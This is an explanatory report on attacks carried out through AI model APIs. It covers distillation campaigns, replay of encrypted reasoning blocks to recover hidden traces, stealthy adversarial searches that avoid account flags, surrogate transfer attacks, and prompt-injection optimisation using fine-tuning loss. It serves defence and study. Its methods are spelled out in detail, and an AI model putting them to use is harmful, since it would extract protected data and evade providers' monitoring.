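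Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace is more useful to a copier than the answer. If someone asks the invoice assistant how much the company owes the printers, the answer "$4,150" gives the student a few tokens that apply to one question. The trace might show the model finding three invoices, noticing that two are duplicates and subtracting a credit note. That gives the student hundreds of tokens and a procedure it can use on other invoices. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillers. Even part of a trace is useful, especially the beginning. Students trained on the first half of traces do much better than students trained on the same amount of text from the second half.

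For this reason the big providers stopped returning reasoning as plain text, and customers now get a summary or nothing. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is why Google quickly went from showing Gemini's traces to hiding them.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges (each one request and its response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

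| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
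| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

DeepSeek's July figure averages over 860,000 exchanges a day, which means that every five hours DeepSeek sent more than the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. But not every exchange is a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, and Moonshot and DeepSeek were also passing their own customers' requests to Claude.

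Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, targeted Claude's reasoning. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer, and Alibaba saved the result as training data for its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, known as transfer stations, which resell access to American models. A proxy service opens thousands of accounts under false identities, pays with fake or stolen cards, and sometimes uses keys stolen from real customers. It spreads the traffic over the provider's own API and the cloud platforms that also host the model. Anthropic calls these networks hydra clusters because a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans. One such network ran more than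 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

A lab can also collect Claude's answers without sending any queries. Proxy services often save their customers' exchanges without telling them, and some sell the logs. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, and Anthropic concludes that it exists to collect exchanges. Xiaomi saved the coding sessions of people who used its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude. Most of that traffic began just as a free trial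 of one MiMo model was ending.

The campaign against OpenAI was smaller. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. According to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the campaign began with a few requests on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users. That average of four requests per user is far too few to trigger an ordinary rate limit. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it shut the operation down. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not say how many attempts succeeded.

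Also in September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says that since at least late 2024 they have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Besides transfer stations, the companies used cloud providers and aggregators (services that offer many models through one interface and hide details of who is sending the requests). They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

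### Who was behind the accounts

Anthropic says it attributed the first three campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its public product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

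This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic has not published the records. OpenAI attributes a core cluster of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but Johnson found no technical evidence in its statement, and OpenAI told him it was withholding further details for security reasons.

The government advisory contains at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used it for later models, but the error makes the rest of the advisory's detailed lists harder to rely on.

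*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside evidence. It compares hidden reasoning recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 with the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In one example, the researchers gave Kimi K3 a physics problem and the first sentence of Opus's reasoning about it. Kimi K3 wrote an answer that began with the same heading and almost the same sentences as Opus's. However, the supplied sentence would have steered any model toward a similar answer, and Kimi could also have picked up Claude's habits from Claude-written text elsewhere.

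Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract the capabilities of American models. China's foreign ministry called this slander in April, according to press reports summarized by 4o4-ai. In July, Moonshot denied that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters when Anthropic used it as an example in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

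### The encrypted-reasoning flaw

A model has to build on its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, even if the provider hides that reasoning from the customer. Storing every customer's reasoning traces would add cost, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent each trace to the customer's software, which passed it back with the next request. They encrypted the traces to keep customers from reading them.

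The encryption hid the text and added an authentication tag, a code computed with a secret key that lets the provider detect any change to the block. A valid tag showed that the provider had produced the block but did not tie it to one conversation, account or model. Panfilov and colleagues infer from their tests that each provider used a single key for all its reasoning blocks. This let customers edit a conversation or switch to a cheaper model halfway through, and let the provider reroute a request to another model, without losing the reasoning.

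But it also meant that anyone could put a block into an unrelated conversation, and the provider's server would decrypt it and add it to the model's context. A researcher named Green had already shown that blocks worked outside their original conversation. Panfilov and colleagues gave blocks produced by strong models to weaker models from the same provider, and got the weaker models to copy out the text. The weaker models had less protection against revealing reasoning, so the attackers never had to defeat the stronger models' safeguards. They also didn't need the key, because the provider's server decrypted the blocks for them.

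Three kinds of sharing made the flaw serious:

- Sharing across sessions let a customer move their own block into a new conversation.
- Sharing across models let them choose the model most willing to copy it out. In July 2026, all the Gemini models tested accepted one another's blocks. So did the Claude models, except that only Fable 5 could use blocks from Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from every earlier generation tested.
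- Sharing across users let a stranger read a block they had found somewhere else.

Outsiders do not have the original traces, so Panfilov and colleagues checked the length of the recovered ones against the number of reasoning tokens that the API reports. They assume this number is exact because customers pay for those tokens. On 120 programming problems, most of the recovered traces had about as many tokens as the API reported. A matching length does not prove that every word is right, but the traces also contained details, such as passwords, that the weaker model could not have guessed.

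Developers often publish logs of their sessions with coding agents, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 blocks from public repositories, decoded them, and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. Those from genuine user sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Some developers had removed private details from the visible text before publishing it, but they could not read the encrypted blocks to remove the details there. In other cases, the model had taken the details from its stored memory of earlier conversations, so they had never appeared in the user's messages.

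The accused companies had been using the same flaw. According to Anthropic, each of Claude's answers came with a reference to its hidden reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek saved that reference, opened a new session and had Claude turn it back into text. OpenAI says the operators of the July campaign carried encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another.

The basic fix is to make the authentication tag also cover an account or conversation identifier, so that a block fails the check anywhere else. OpenAI closed the route that let someone holding another user's block recover its contents, and strengthened the separation between users, organizations and model families. It also began checking streamed output for exposed reasoning and withholding any it finds. It still has to bring partner-hosted copies of its models up to the same standard. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de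 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read traces from recent ones, and that a trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only for the organization that requested it. After the providers acknowledged the report, Panfilov and colleagues could not repeat their attacks.

Binding cannot stop a customer from getting a strong model to reveal its reasoning within the original conversation, so Anthropic also restricts changes to the conversation. On Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts opened since August 31 cannot alter the system prompt, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning, because distillers often edited these to draw the reasoning out. Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten them or correct a mistake, and some had to adapt their software.

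### How well distillation works

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that training a model on a chatbot's answers mostly copies the chatbot's style. They fine-tuned open models on answers from ChatGPT, and human raters thought the copies were about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the copies had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but little of its accuracy, except on tasks that the training data covered well. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding data, since increasing the data from 25 million to 150 million tokens barely improved a 13-billion-parameter model.

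Later results, including those of Nie and colleagues, are more favorable to distillation. Quanta Magazine reports that the NovaSky lab at the University of California, Berkeley, found distillation effective for training reasoning models. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained on reasoning steps from the 405-billion-parameter version, matched or beat the larger model on some sets of questions, although the larger model had to answer without worked examples.

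These findings are compatible with those of 2023. Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker base models on ordinary chatbot answers, which contain little reasoning, and tested the copies on facts. Imitating ChatGPT's style doesn't teach a model facts it never learned. A recent base model already knows a lot, and it can learn from reasoning traces how to use that knowledge on hard problems whose answers the copier can check. Students with weaker base models learn much less from the same traces. So distillation can greatly improve a model that is already good, at least on the kinds of task the traces cover, but the copier still has to build or obtain that model first.

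None of the accusations includes a measurement of how much distillation improved Qwen, Kimi or GLM. Measuring that would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the copied data and one without. Anthropic says that in its own research distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. It also says that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data. That objection is fair, but it does not show how much the data contributed.

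The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is a key step in giving a model its initial reasoning habits, which requires reasoning traces that the API is supposed to hide. He also thinks distillation explains why some Chinese models' responses identify them as Claude. But he doubts that using Claude within reinforcement learning has had a substantial effect, because there were very few samples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report are few enough to fit his argument, but Alibaba's 151 million are not.

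*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions on AI models. Fudan University (2026) rejects the label "adversarial distillation" and says American companies are presenting a widely accepted industry technique as theft. Fortune (2026) also asks where theft ends and standard practice begins. The accusers themselves agree that distillation is a legitimate method.

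The dispute comes partly from using one name for different acts. Paying for an API and training a competing model on its answers breaks the provider's terms but involves no intrusion. Opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud, whatever the answers are used for. Decoding hidden reasoning defeats a security measure, even when the customer has paid for the tokens. "Attack" is a reasonable word for the second and third acts. For the first, the word mostly reflects the provider's commercial interest, although Anthropic also objects on safety grounds, because a model trained on Claude's answers does not inherit the safeguards Anthropic builds around Claude.

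### What defenses achieve and what they cost

Since a single request looks ordinary, providers look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. Any customer might send it, but when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow ability, they are probably collecting training data. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing also reveal that accounts belong to the same network. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, sent synchronized traffic and seemed to be dividing one large job among themselves.

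Anthropic then tries to trace the accounts to an organization so that it can act against the whole network. According to KultureGeek, it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an operation began. These measures also affect honest customers. Anthropic demands proof of identity from accounts that show signs of abuse, and it has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and startups because distillers often posed as them. Someone who bought access from a reseller in good faith may lose it.

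Detecting a network does not necessarily stop it, either. Alibaba had a second pool of accounts ready, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Distillers can also switch to a different model. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities after the model's safeguards hindered the attempt, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model, which it judged less well protected.

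Anthropic also uses classifiers, models that examine requests and block attempts to extract reasoning. One unnamed lab tested such defenses by sending over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. On September 24, Anthropic began charging for some blocked requests so that this kind of search would be expensive.

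Innocent customers could also have to pay the charge. Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request separately, a company that sends a million legitimate requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked, and might have to pay for them.

Summarizing the reasoning makes each answer less useful as training data because it leaves out steps. Rewording alone does little. In an experiment with an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, student models learned about as much mathematics from paraphrased reasoning as from the original. But a developer would want to see the omitted steps when the invoice assistant pays the wrong amount. Customers also still pay for the hidden tokens and cannot judge whether the model used them sensibly.

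The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. Attackers who are refused outright open another account, but they may keep collecting answers that are only slightly worse. However, the agencies also report that distillers run elaborate quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Honest customers are less likely to run these checks, so if a provider wrongly suspects one, the customer's product, such as an invoice assistant, gets worse without the customer knowing why. Few APIs now return the logprobs that would help to reveal the change.

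When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it limited the model's ability on requests that appeared to involve developing frontier language models, without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that the boundary between such work and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry, and that classifiers of this kind have often flagged harmless requests. It contrasts this with Anthropic's response to suspected distillation, which was to switch the user to an Opus model and say so. Fortune quotes Anthropic's apology for having made "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Openly switching models gives distillers more warning, but it also lets honest customers complain or go elsewhere.

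The best evidence that a provider can reduce extraction is in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026). Early figures suggest that Anthropic's new measures cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. The measures include the restrictions on moving and editing reasoning, two classifiers, and the faster bans, usage caps and charges. Anthropic does not attribute the drop to any single measure. It also says it turned away significant revenue, equivalent to trillions of tokens of traffic.

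The figure refers to reasoning tokens extracted from Claude, which fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of their earlier number. It would not include extraction that Anthropic fails to recognize, or anything distillers took from other companies' models. The range is also wide. If Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day fell in the same proportion, between 30,000 and 300,000 would remain. At 300,000 a day, it would take less than two months to pass the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. The measures also do little to protect final answers, which a proxy service can still record while its customers use Claude for ordinary work.

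## Using an API to prepare attacks on other systems

A dishonest supplier who emails a doctored PDF to the invoice assistant gets no reply and may have only one try. But the supplier can open an account with the provider of the assistant's model, paste the same invoice into a prompt and see what the model does with it, as often as they can afford. Large models are so expensive to train that many products use the same few, and an attacker can use the API to one of these models to test attacks on all the products that use it. MITRE warns that systems relying on the same model "share the same vulnerabilities".

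That is true of the model but not necessarily of the product. In the formula o = g(f(x, c)), the supplier's test and the assistant share only the model, f. The supplier has to guess the context, c, which comes from others. The product may also filter the model's inputs or outputs, and it may run a different version from the one the supplier tested. (Finding out which model a product uses is a separate task.) A weakness found in the test works against the product only if these differences don't block it.

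### Searching with scores or with decisions

Many attacks rely on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker can find one by making a small change to an input, querying the target model, keeping the change if it moved the output closer to a wrong answer, and repeating.

The invoice fraud model described earlier flags any invoice above $10,000 from a vendor with one year on file. If the service returns scores, a vendor who lowers an invoice from $30,000 to $29,000 sees the score fall from 0.982 to 0.978 and learns that a lower amount helps. If the service returns only "flagged" or "passed", both invoices come back "flagged", so the vendor can't tell that the lower amount helped.

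Real inputs contain many more numbers. A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, so measuring the effect of each pixel separately takes 785 queries for a single step. Attackers save queries by altering many pixels at once in random directions, but a score-based search still commonly takes hundreds or thousands of queries per input. It also needs scores precise enough to show a small change. Providers have been withdrawing such scores, and in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) doubt that any security system would return them.

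A decision-based search works without scores. The attacker takes one input that the system flags and one that it passes, and repeatedly tests the midpoint to locate the boundary between them. They then look for directions in which the boundary lies closer to the original input. The first attack of this kind needed more than 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably, but later ones need far fewer. In tests on a standard image classifier, the HopSkipJump attack typically took 3,591 queries and the RayS attack took 328 to find alterations of the same size.

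The attacker must be able to see the model's decision and submit many variants of one input. Commercial services are harder to attack in practice because they accept only ordinary image files, which store color values as whole numbers, and many published attacks depend on finer differences. When attacking a commercial detector of sexual images, Debenedetti and colleagues had to make changes that people could notice, although these did not hide what the pictures showed.

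### Why counting queries misleads

A security system exists to catch bad inputs, and it may suspend an account that sends too many of them. A query that the system passes costs the attacker almost nothing by comparison. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore measure the cost of an attack as

cost = (all queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c_flagged)

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of being caught.

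Suppose the vendor with one year on file wants to find the $10,000 limit to within $100, and knows only that it lies between $0 and $30,000. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time takes nine queries. The first five are $15,000 (flagged), $7,500 (passed), $11,250 (flagged), $9,375 (passed) and about $10,312 (flagged). In total, the system flags five of the nine invoices. If the vendor instead starts at $100 and goes up in steps of $100, the search takes 101 queries, and the system flags only the last. A company that suspends vendors after three flagged invoices would therefore stop the nine-query search at its fifth query but miss the 101-query search.

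Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this is the egg-dropping puzzle, where the goal is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. One compromise is a coarse climb followed by a fine one, which for 300 possible steps needs at most about 35 queries and triggers two flags.

The researchers built a stealthy version of RayS on this principle and tested it and the original against the commercial detector. The original needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The stealthy version needed 311, and 79 were flagged. The service they tested charges the same for every query and doesn't penalize users for flagged ones, so they estimated the consequences from Meta's published policy, which restricts an account after seven violations. Under that policy, the original attack would use up 25 accounts (172/7, rounded up) and the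 stealthy one 12. The stealthy attack makes 86 more queries but triggers 93 fewer flags, so it is cheaper if being flagged costs more than about 0.92 times as much as an ordinary query.

A stealthier attack does not always save money. In a test that limited the total alteration to an image, the stealthy version of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by about a third but made more than 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. It therefore saves money only if a flag costs over 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that this ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000 on large social networks, so the stealthy version could cost more or less than the original there.

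A provider can also look for the long runs of nearly identical inputs that make up the search. The stealthy attacks are not designed to hide this pattern, but a provider can detect it only if the attacker runs the search on the provider's service.

### Preparing the attack on a surrogate

An attacker can instead use a surrogate model to search for inputs that might work against the target. Because they have the surrogate's weights, they can calculate how its output responds to every part of the input at once, rather than estimating this from queries. The attack succeeds only if those inputs transfer, meaning they also work on the target.

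In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker can train a surrogate from the target's decisions alone. Their target was a classifier of handwritten digits that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on data the researchers uploaded. They could not see its design or weights. They wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the API label them, and trained a small network on the labels. They then altered each digit in the direction that most changed the surrogate's answer and had the API label the new digits too. Each round doubled the number of examples, and six rounds produced 6,400.

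The resulting surrogate was only 67% accurate, but MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. That figure rose to 84.24% when the researchers started from 150 images in a public test set. The surrogate's decision boundaries only had to be roughly where the target's were. Papernot and colleagues conclude that the surrogate's design has limited influence on the attack's success, but transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76% across the nine designs they compared, a difference that matters to an attacker who gets only one try.

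Doubling the examples each round soon requires a large number of queries. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reduced that number by random sampling. With 800 queries to each classifier, they prepared adversarial examples that Amazon's got wrong 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Training a surrogate on a security system's decisions still carries some of the risk described above, because the attacker needs labels for bad inputs as well as good ones.

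Public models now often make that training unnecessary. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three public versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Their method, O-Attack, alters a picture until CLIP's internal representation of it resembles that of a different scene, such as a street market. It favors alterations that work on all three versions, in several late layers and on random crops of the picture, so the result depends less on the quirks of any one model.

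They tested the pictures on 10 commercial models, which they had not queried during preparation. With each color value changed by at most 16 steps out of 255, an average of 77.1% of the pictures made the models describe something close to the chosen scene. Another language model judged whether two descriptions were close enough. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. Two older methods averaged 2.1% and 0.6%, while the best earlier method reached 65.5%. On six of the models, lowering the limit to eight steps cut the success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%. More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. The attack worked on GPT-5.5 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with a high level of it.

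Some results overstate how well attacks transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the usual test allows 16 steps and counts any wrong answer as a success, so a picture may succeed just because it is badly distorted. O-Attack's main test has the same 16-step limit but requires a particular wrong answer, which distortion alone would rarely produce.

It is also hard to predict which surrogate will work. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), attacks prepared on logistic regression, one of the simplest models, misled language models classifying network traffic in about half of cases, as often as attacks prepared on a more complex surrogate. But *NetGuise* (2026), also on network traffic, reports that attacks prepared on its simpler surrogate worked poorly against more expressive classifiers.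 *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that text that gets round a model's refusals can transfer too, with a fraction of the computation, but *Snare* (2026) found almost no transfer between a model and a copy with a defensive adapter.

### The fine-tuning interface as a source of scores

An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice wants the model to give a particular answer, so the ideal score for those instructions would be the probability of that answer. Providers have restricted the logprobs that would show this probability. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar score from Google's fine-tuning interface for Gemini.

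When a customer fine-tunes a model, the API reports the training loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to give the answer in each example. Developers watch it fall to check that training is working. Labunets and colleagues submitted candidate attacks as the example inputs and the answer they wanted as the example output. They set the learning rate, which controls how far training moves the weights, so low that the model hardly changed. The reported loss therefore measured how unlikely the original model was to give the wanted answer to each candidate. In principle, a candidate that lowers the loss by 0.69 makes that answer twice as likely, because e^0.69 is about 2.

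The actual signal was noisier. The researchers' tests suggest that the loss Google reported was the negative logprob of the whole answer plus an unknown amount that depended on the input. Each candidate is a different input, so this amount makes their losses harder to compare, especially when the answer is short. But when the researchers compared ten candidates, the one with the lowest loss was usually among the best few. The interface also returned the losses in shuffled order. The shuffle was the same for every job of a given size, so the researchers could approximately recover it from a job whose losses they could rank in advance.

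Each attack started from an instruction that people had written. Over 45 rounds, the search chose 20 tokens to put before the instruction and 20 to put after it. In each round, one fine-tuning job found the most promising position, and another tried about 1,000 replacement tokens there. Each attack therefore took 90 jobs, which together scored about 90,000 candidates.

The researchers tested 40 examples of indirect prompt injection from PurpleLlama, a public set of security tests. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the attacker's answer without mentioning an attempt to override its instructions. As a control, they repeated the search with random numbers in place of the losses.

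| Target | Handwritten instruction | Search with random numbers | Search with training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The control shows that nearly half of the improvement came from trying many variants and keeping the best. Using the training loss added the remaining 21 points or so. The attacks worked on only about 10 to 20% of examples when the instruction was to send the user to a fake password page.

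Google did not charge for the fine-tuning jobs, and all the attacks together cost less than $10 in ordinary queries, but they took about 15 hours per example for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In earlier tests, Google had found success rates of 0 to 9% after 15 million queries, but it was looking for strings that would work in many situations, whereas Labunets and colleagues tailored each attack to one prompt.

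The researchers reported the attack to Google in November 2024. In April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate, so that any training would noticeably change the model. It also raised the minimum batch size, the number of examples behind each reported loss, from one to four, so attackers could no longer match a loss to a single candidate. OpenAI had raised its own minimum learning rate around January 2025, although the researchers had not sent it a report.

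Labunets and colleagues doubt that such limits are a lasting solution and describe the conflict between useful metrics and security as fundamental. Developers need control over the learning rate, since the best value depends on the data and low rates often make training more stable. Shuffling the losses differently each time would slow an attacker but not stop them, and scanning the training data for malicious text misses disguised text. The attack also looked just like ordinary fine-tuning to the provider.

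A minimum learning rate seems to conflict less with the needs of honest developers. A job that leaves the weights unchanged is useless to someone who wants a better model, so the minimum hardly restricts honest developers as long as it is below the rates they actually use. The batch limit restricts them more, because a developer with a small data set may want to see which individual examples the model handles poorly, and the attacker wants exactly the same information.

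### What carries over to a product

Labunets and colleagues also tried their finished attacks on other versions of Gemini, which gives a direct test of MITRE's warning.

| Prepared on | Tried on | Handwritten instruction | Search with random numbers | Search with training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
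| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |

The attacks still worked more than half the time, so moving to another version of a model does not make a product safe. But the advantage of using the training loss shrank from about 21 points to between 0.5 and 11. Most of the success that carried over came from a general weakness of these models, which attackers could have exploited almost as well without the fine-tuning interface. The newest model in the test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was the most vulnerable. Labunets and colleagues suggest that it may be better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

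These tests changed the model and kept the prompt the same. The researchers knew the full system prompt and the user's question when they prepared each attack. A supplier attacking the invoice assistant would know neither, so the rates in the table are probably higher than the supplier could expect.

Attacks that use images seem to depend less on the prompt. Nie, Zhang and colleagues asked six commercial models a variety of questions about O-Attack's pictures, and accuracy fell from 60.7% on the original pictures to 16.1%, even though the attack had not been tailored to any of the questions. A product's hidden instructions could still affect the result, for example by requiring the model to compare a picture with other records.

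A filter helps only if it has different weaknesses from the model it protects. O-Attack also works on models that screen images for unsafe content. It reduced GPT-5.5's detection rate for unsafe pictures from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. If a company uses one such model to check the inputs of another, the same picture may fool both. The person who approves the invoice assistant's payments can compare the bank details with the supplier's contract, which an attack on the model does not change.

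### Checking an attack before using it

Since transfer is uncertain, an attacker will usually want to test an attack before relying on it. MITRE's *Verify Attack* describes two ways to test, through an inference API or on an offline copy of the model. The attacker can then use the attack whenever they choose. If the same model runs on thousands of phones or cameras, one test may be enough for many targets.

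ATLAS describes an authorized exercise, *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, in which a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) obtained the target model and its data, then searched offline for inputs that would mislead the model. Monitoring might have caught this long search if the team had run it on the live service. The team sent the finished inputs to the production system's API to confirm that they worked, and later replayed them in the actual attack.

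An attacker needs very few queries to check whether an attack works on the target. If each of three pictures independently has a 77% chance of fooling the target, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.23³, or about 99%, and three queries are enough to find out which. Language models answer partly at random, so one success does not prove that an attack is reliable. The attacker can try it ten times without triggering a rate limit. Ten successes are good evidence that the attack works more than 65% of the time, because an attack with a 65% success rate would succeed ten times in a row with a probability of only 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%.

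Attackers' tests are hard to notice. The provider sees the test but cannot tell which product the attacker plans to attack, and the company that runs the product sees nothing until the attack arrives. If the attacker tests on an offline copy, because the model is open-weight or someone has stolen the weights, the provider sees nothing either.

Testing an attack on the provider's API shows only whether it works on the model. The attacker has to try it on the product to find out whether it also gets past the product's own prompt and filters, and the company may notice. The company can make earlier tests less useful by changing its prompt, filters or model version, but the Gemini results suggest that a new model version alone will stop only some attacks.

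## Reaching a model only as the user of a product

An attacker who can only type into a product built around a model, such as an invoice assistant, learns less about the model than an API customer would. But the product may connect the model to private data and tools that an API customer can't reach.

### What a product takes away and what it adds

A dishonest employee who wants to misuse the invoice assistant could also open their own account with the provider and call the same model directly.

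| | Calling the model's API | Typing into the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The caller chooses them | The employee may not know them |
| Settings, such as randomness | The caller can adjust some | The developer has fixed them |
| Output | All the text, sometimes with logprobs | The final message only |
| System prompt | The caller writes it | The developer wrote it and hides it |
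| Private data | Whatever the caller supplies | The company's invoices and past payments |
| Tools | The caller's own | Looking up payments and drafting new ones |
| Who can log the queries | The provider | The provider and the company |

The restrictions make the model harder to study through the product. The private data and the tools make the product worth attacking anyway.

A tool connected to a model can give an attacker access to more than the model itself, as a case in MITRE's ATLAS shows. MathGPT solved math problems by having the model GPT-3 write a short program, which the application then ran. According to MITRE, a user got the model to write a program that displayed the server's settings, including the developer's unprotected API key. The user could have used the key to run up charges on the developer's account. Nobody could have obtained the key by querying GPT-3 directly, because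 it was stored on MathGPT's server.

Products also leak information that their developers meant to hide, both in their answers and in by-products such as logs and error messages. If an error message in the invoice assistant included the model version, for example, the employee would know which model to practice on. In two well-known cases, security products leaked information through scores they produced as a by-product.

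### Proofpoint's email filter

Proofpoint sells companies a filter for incoming email. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers explained at the 2019 DerbyCon security conference how to copy the filter's model.

A spammer should learn at most whether a message got through such a filter, but Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into email headers, the technical information that mail programs normally hide. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), named after the flaw's entry in a public register, explains how the scores could get out. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, the company's mail server could bounce the message back with the header attached. An outsider could therefore obtain scores without an account.

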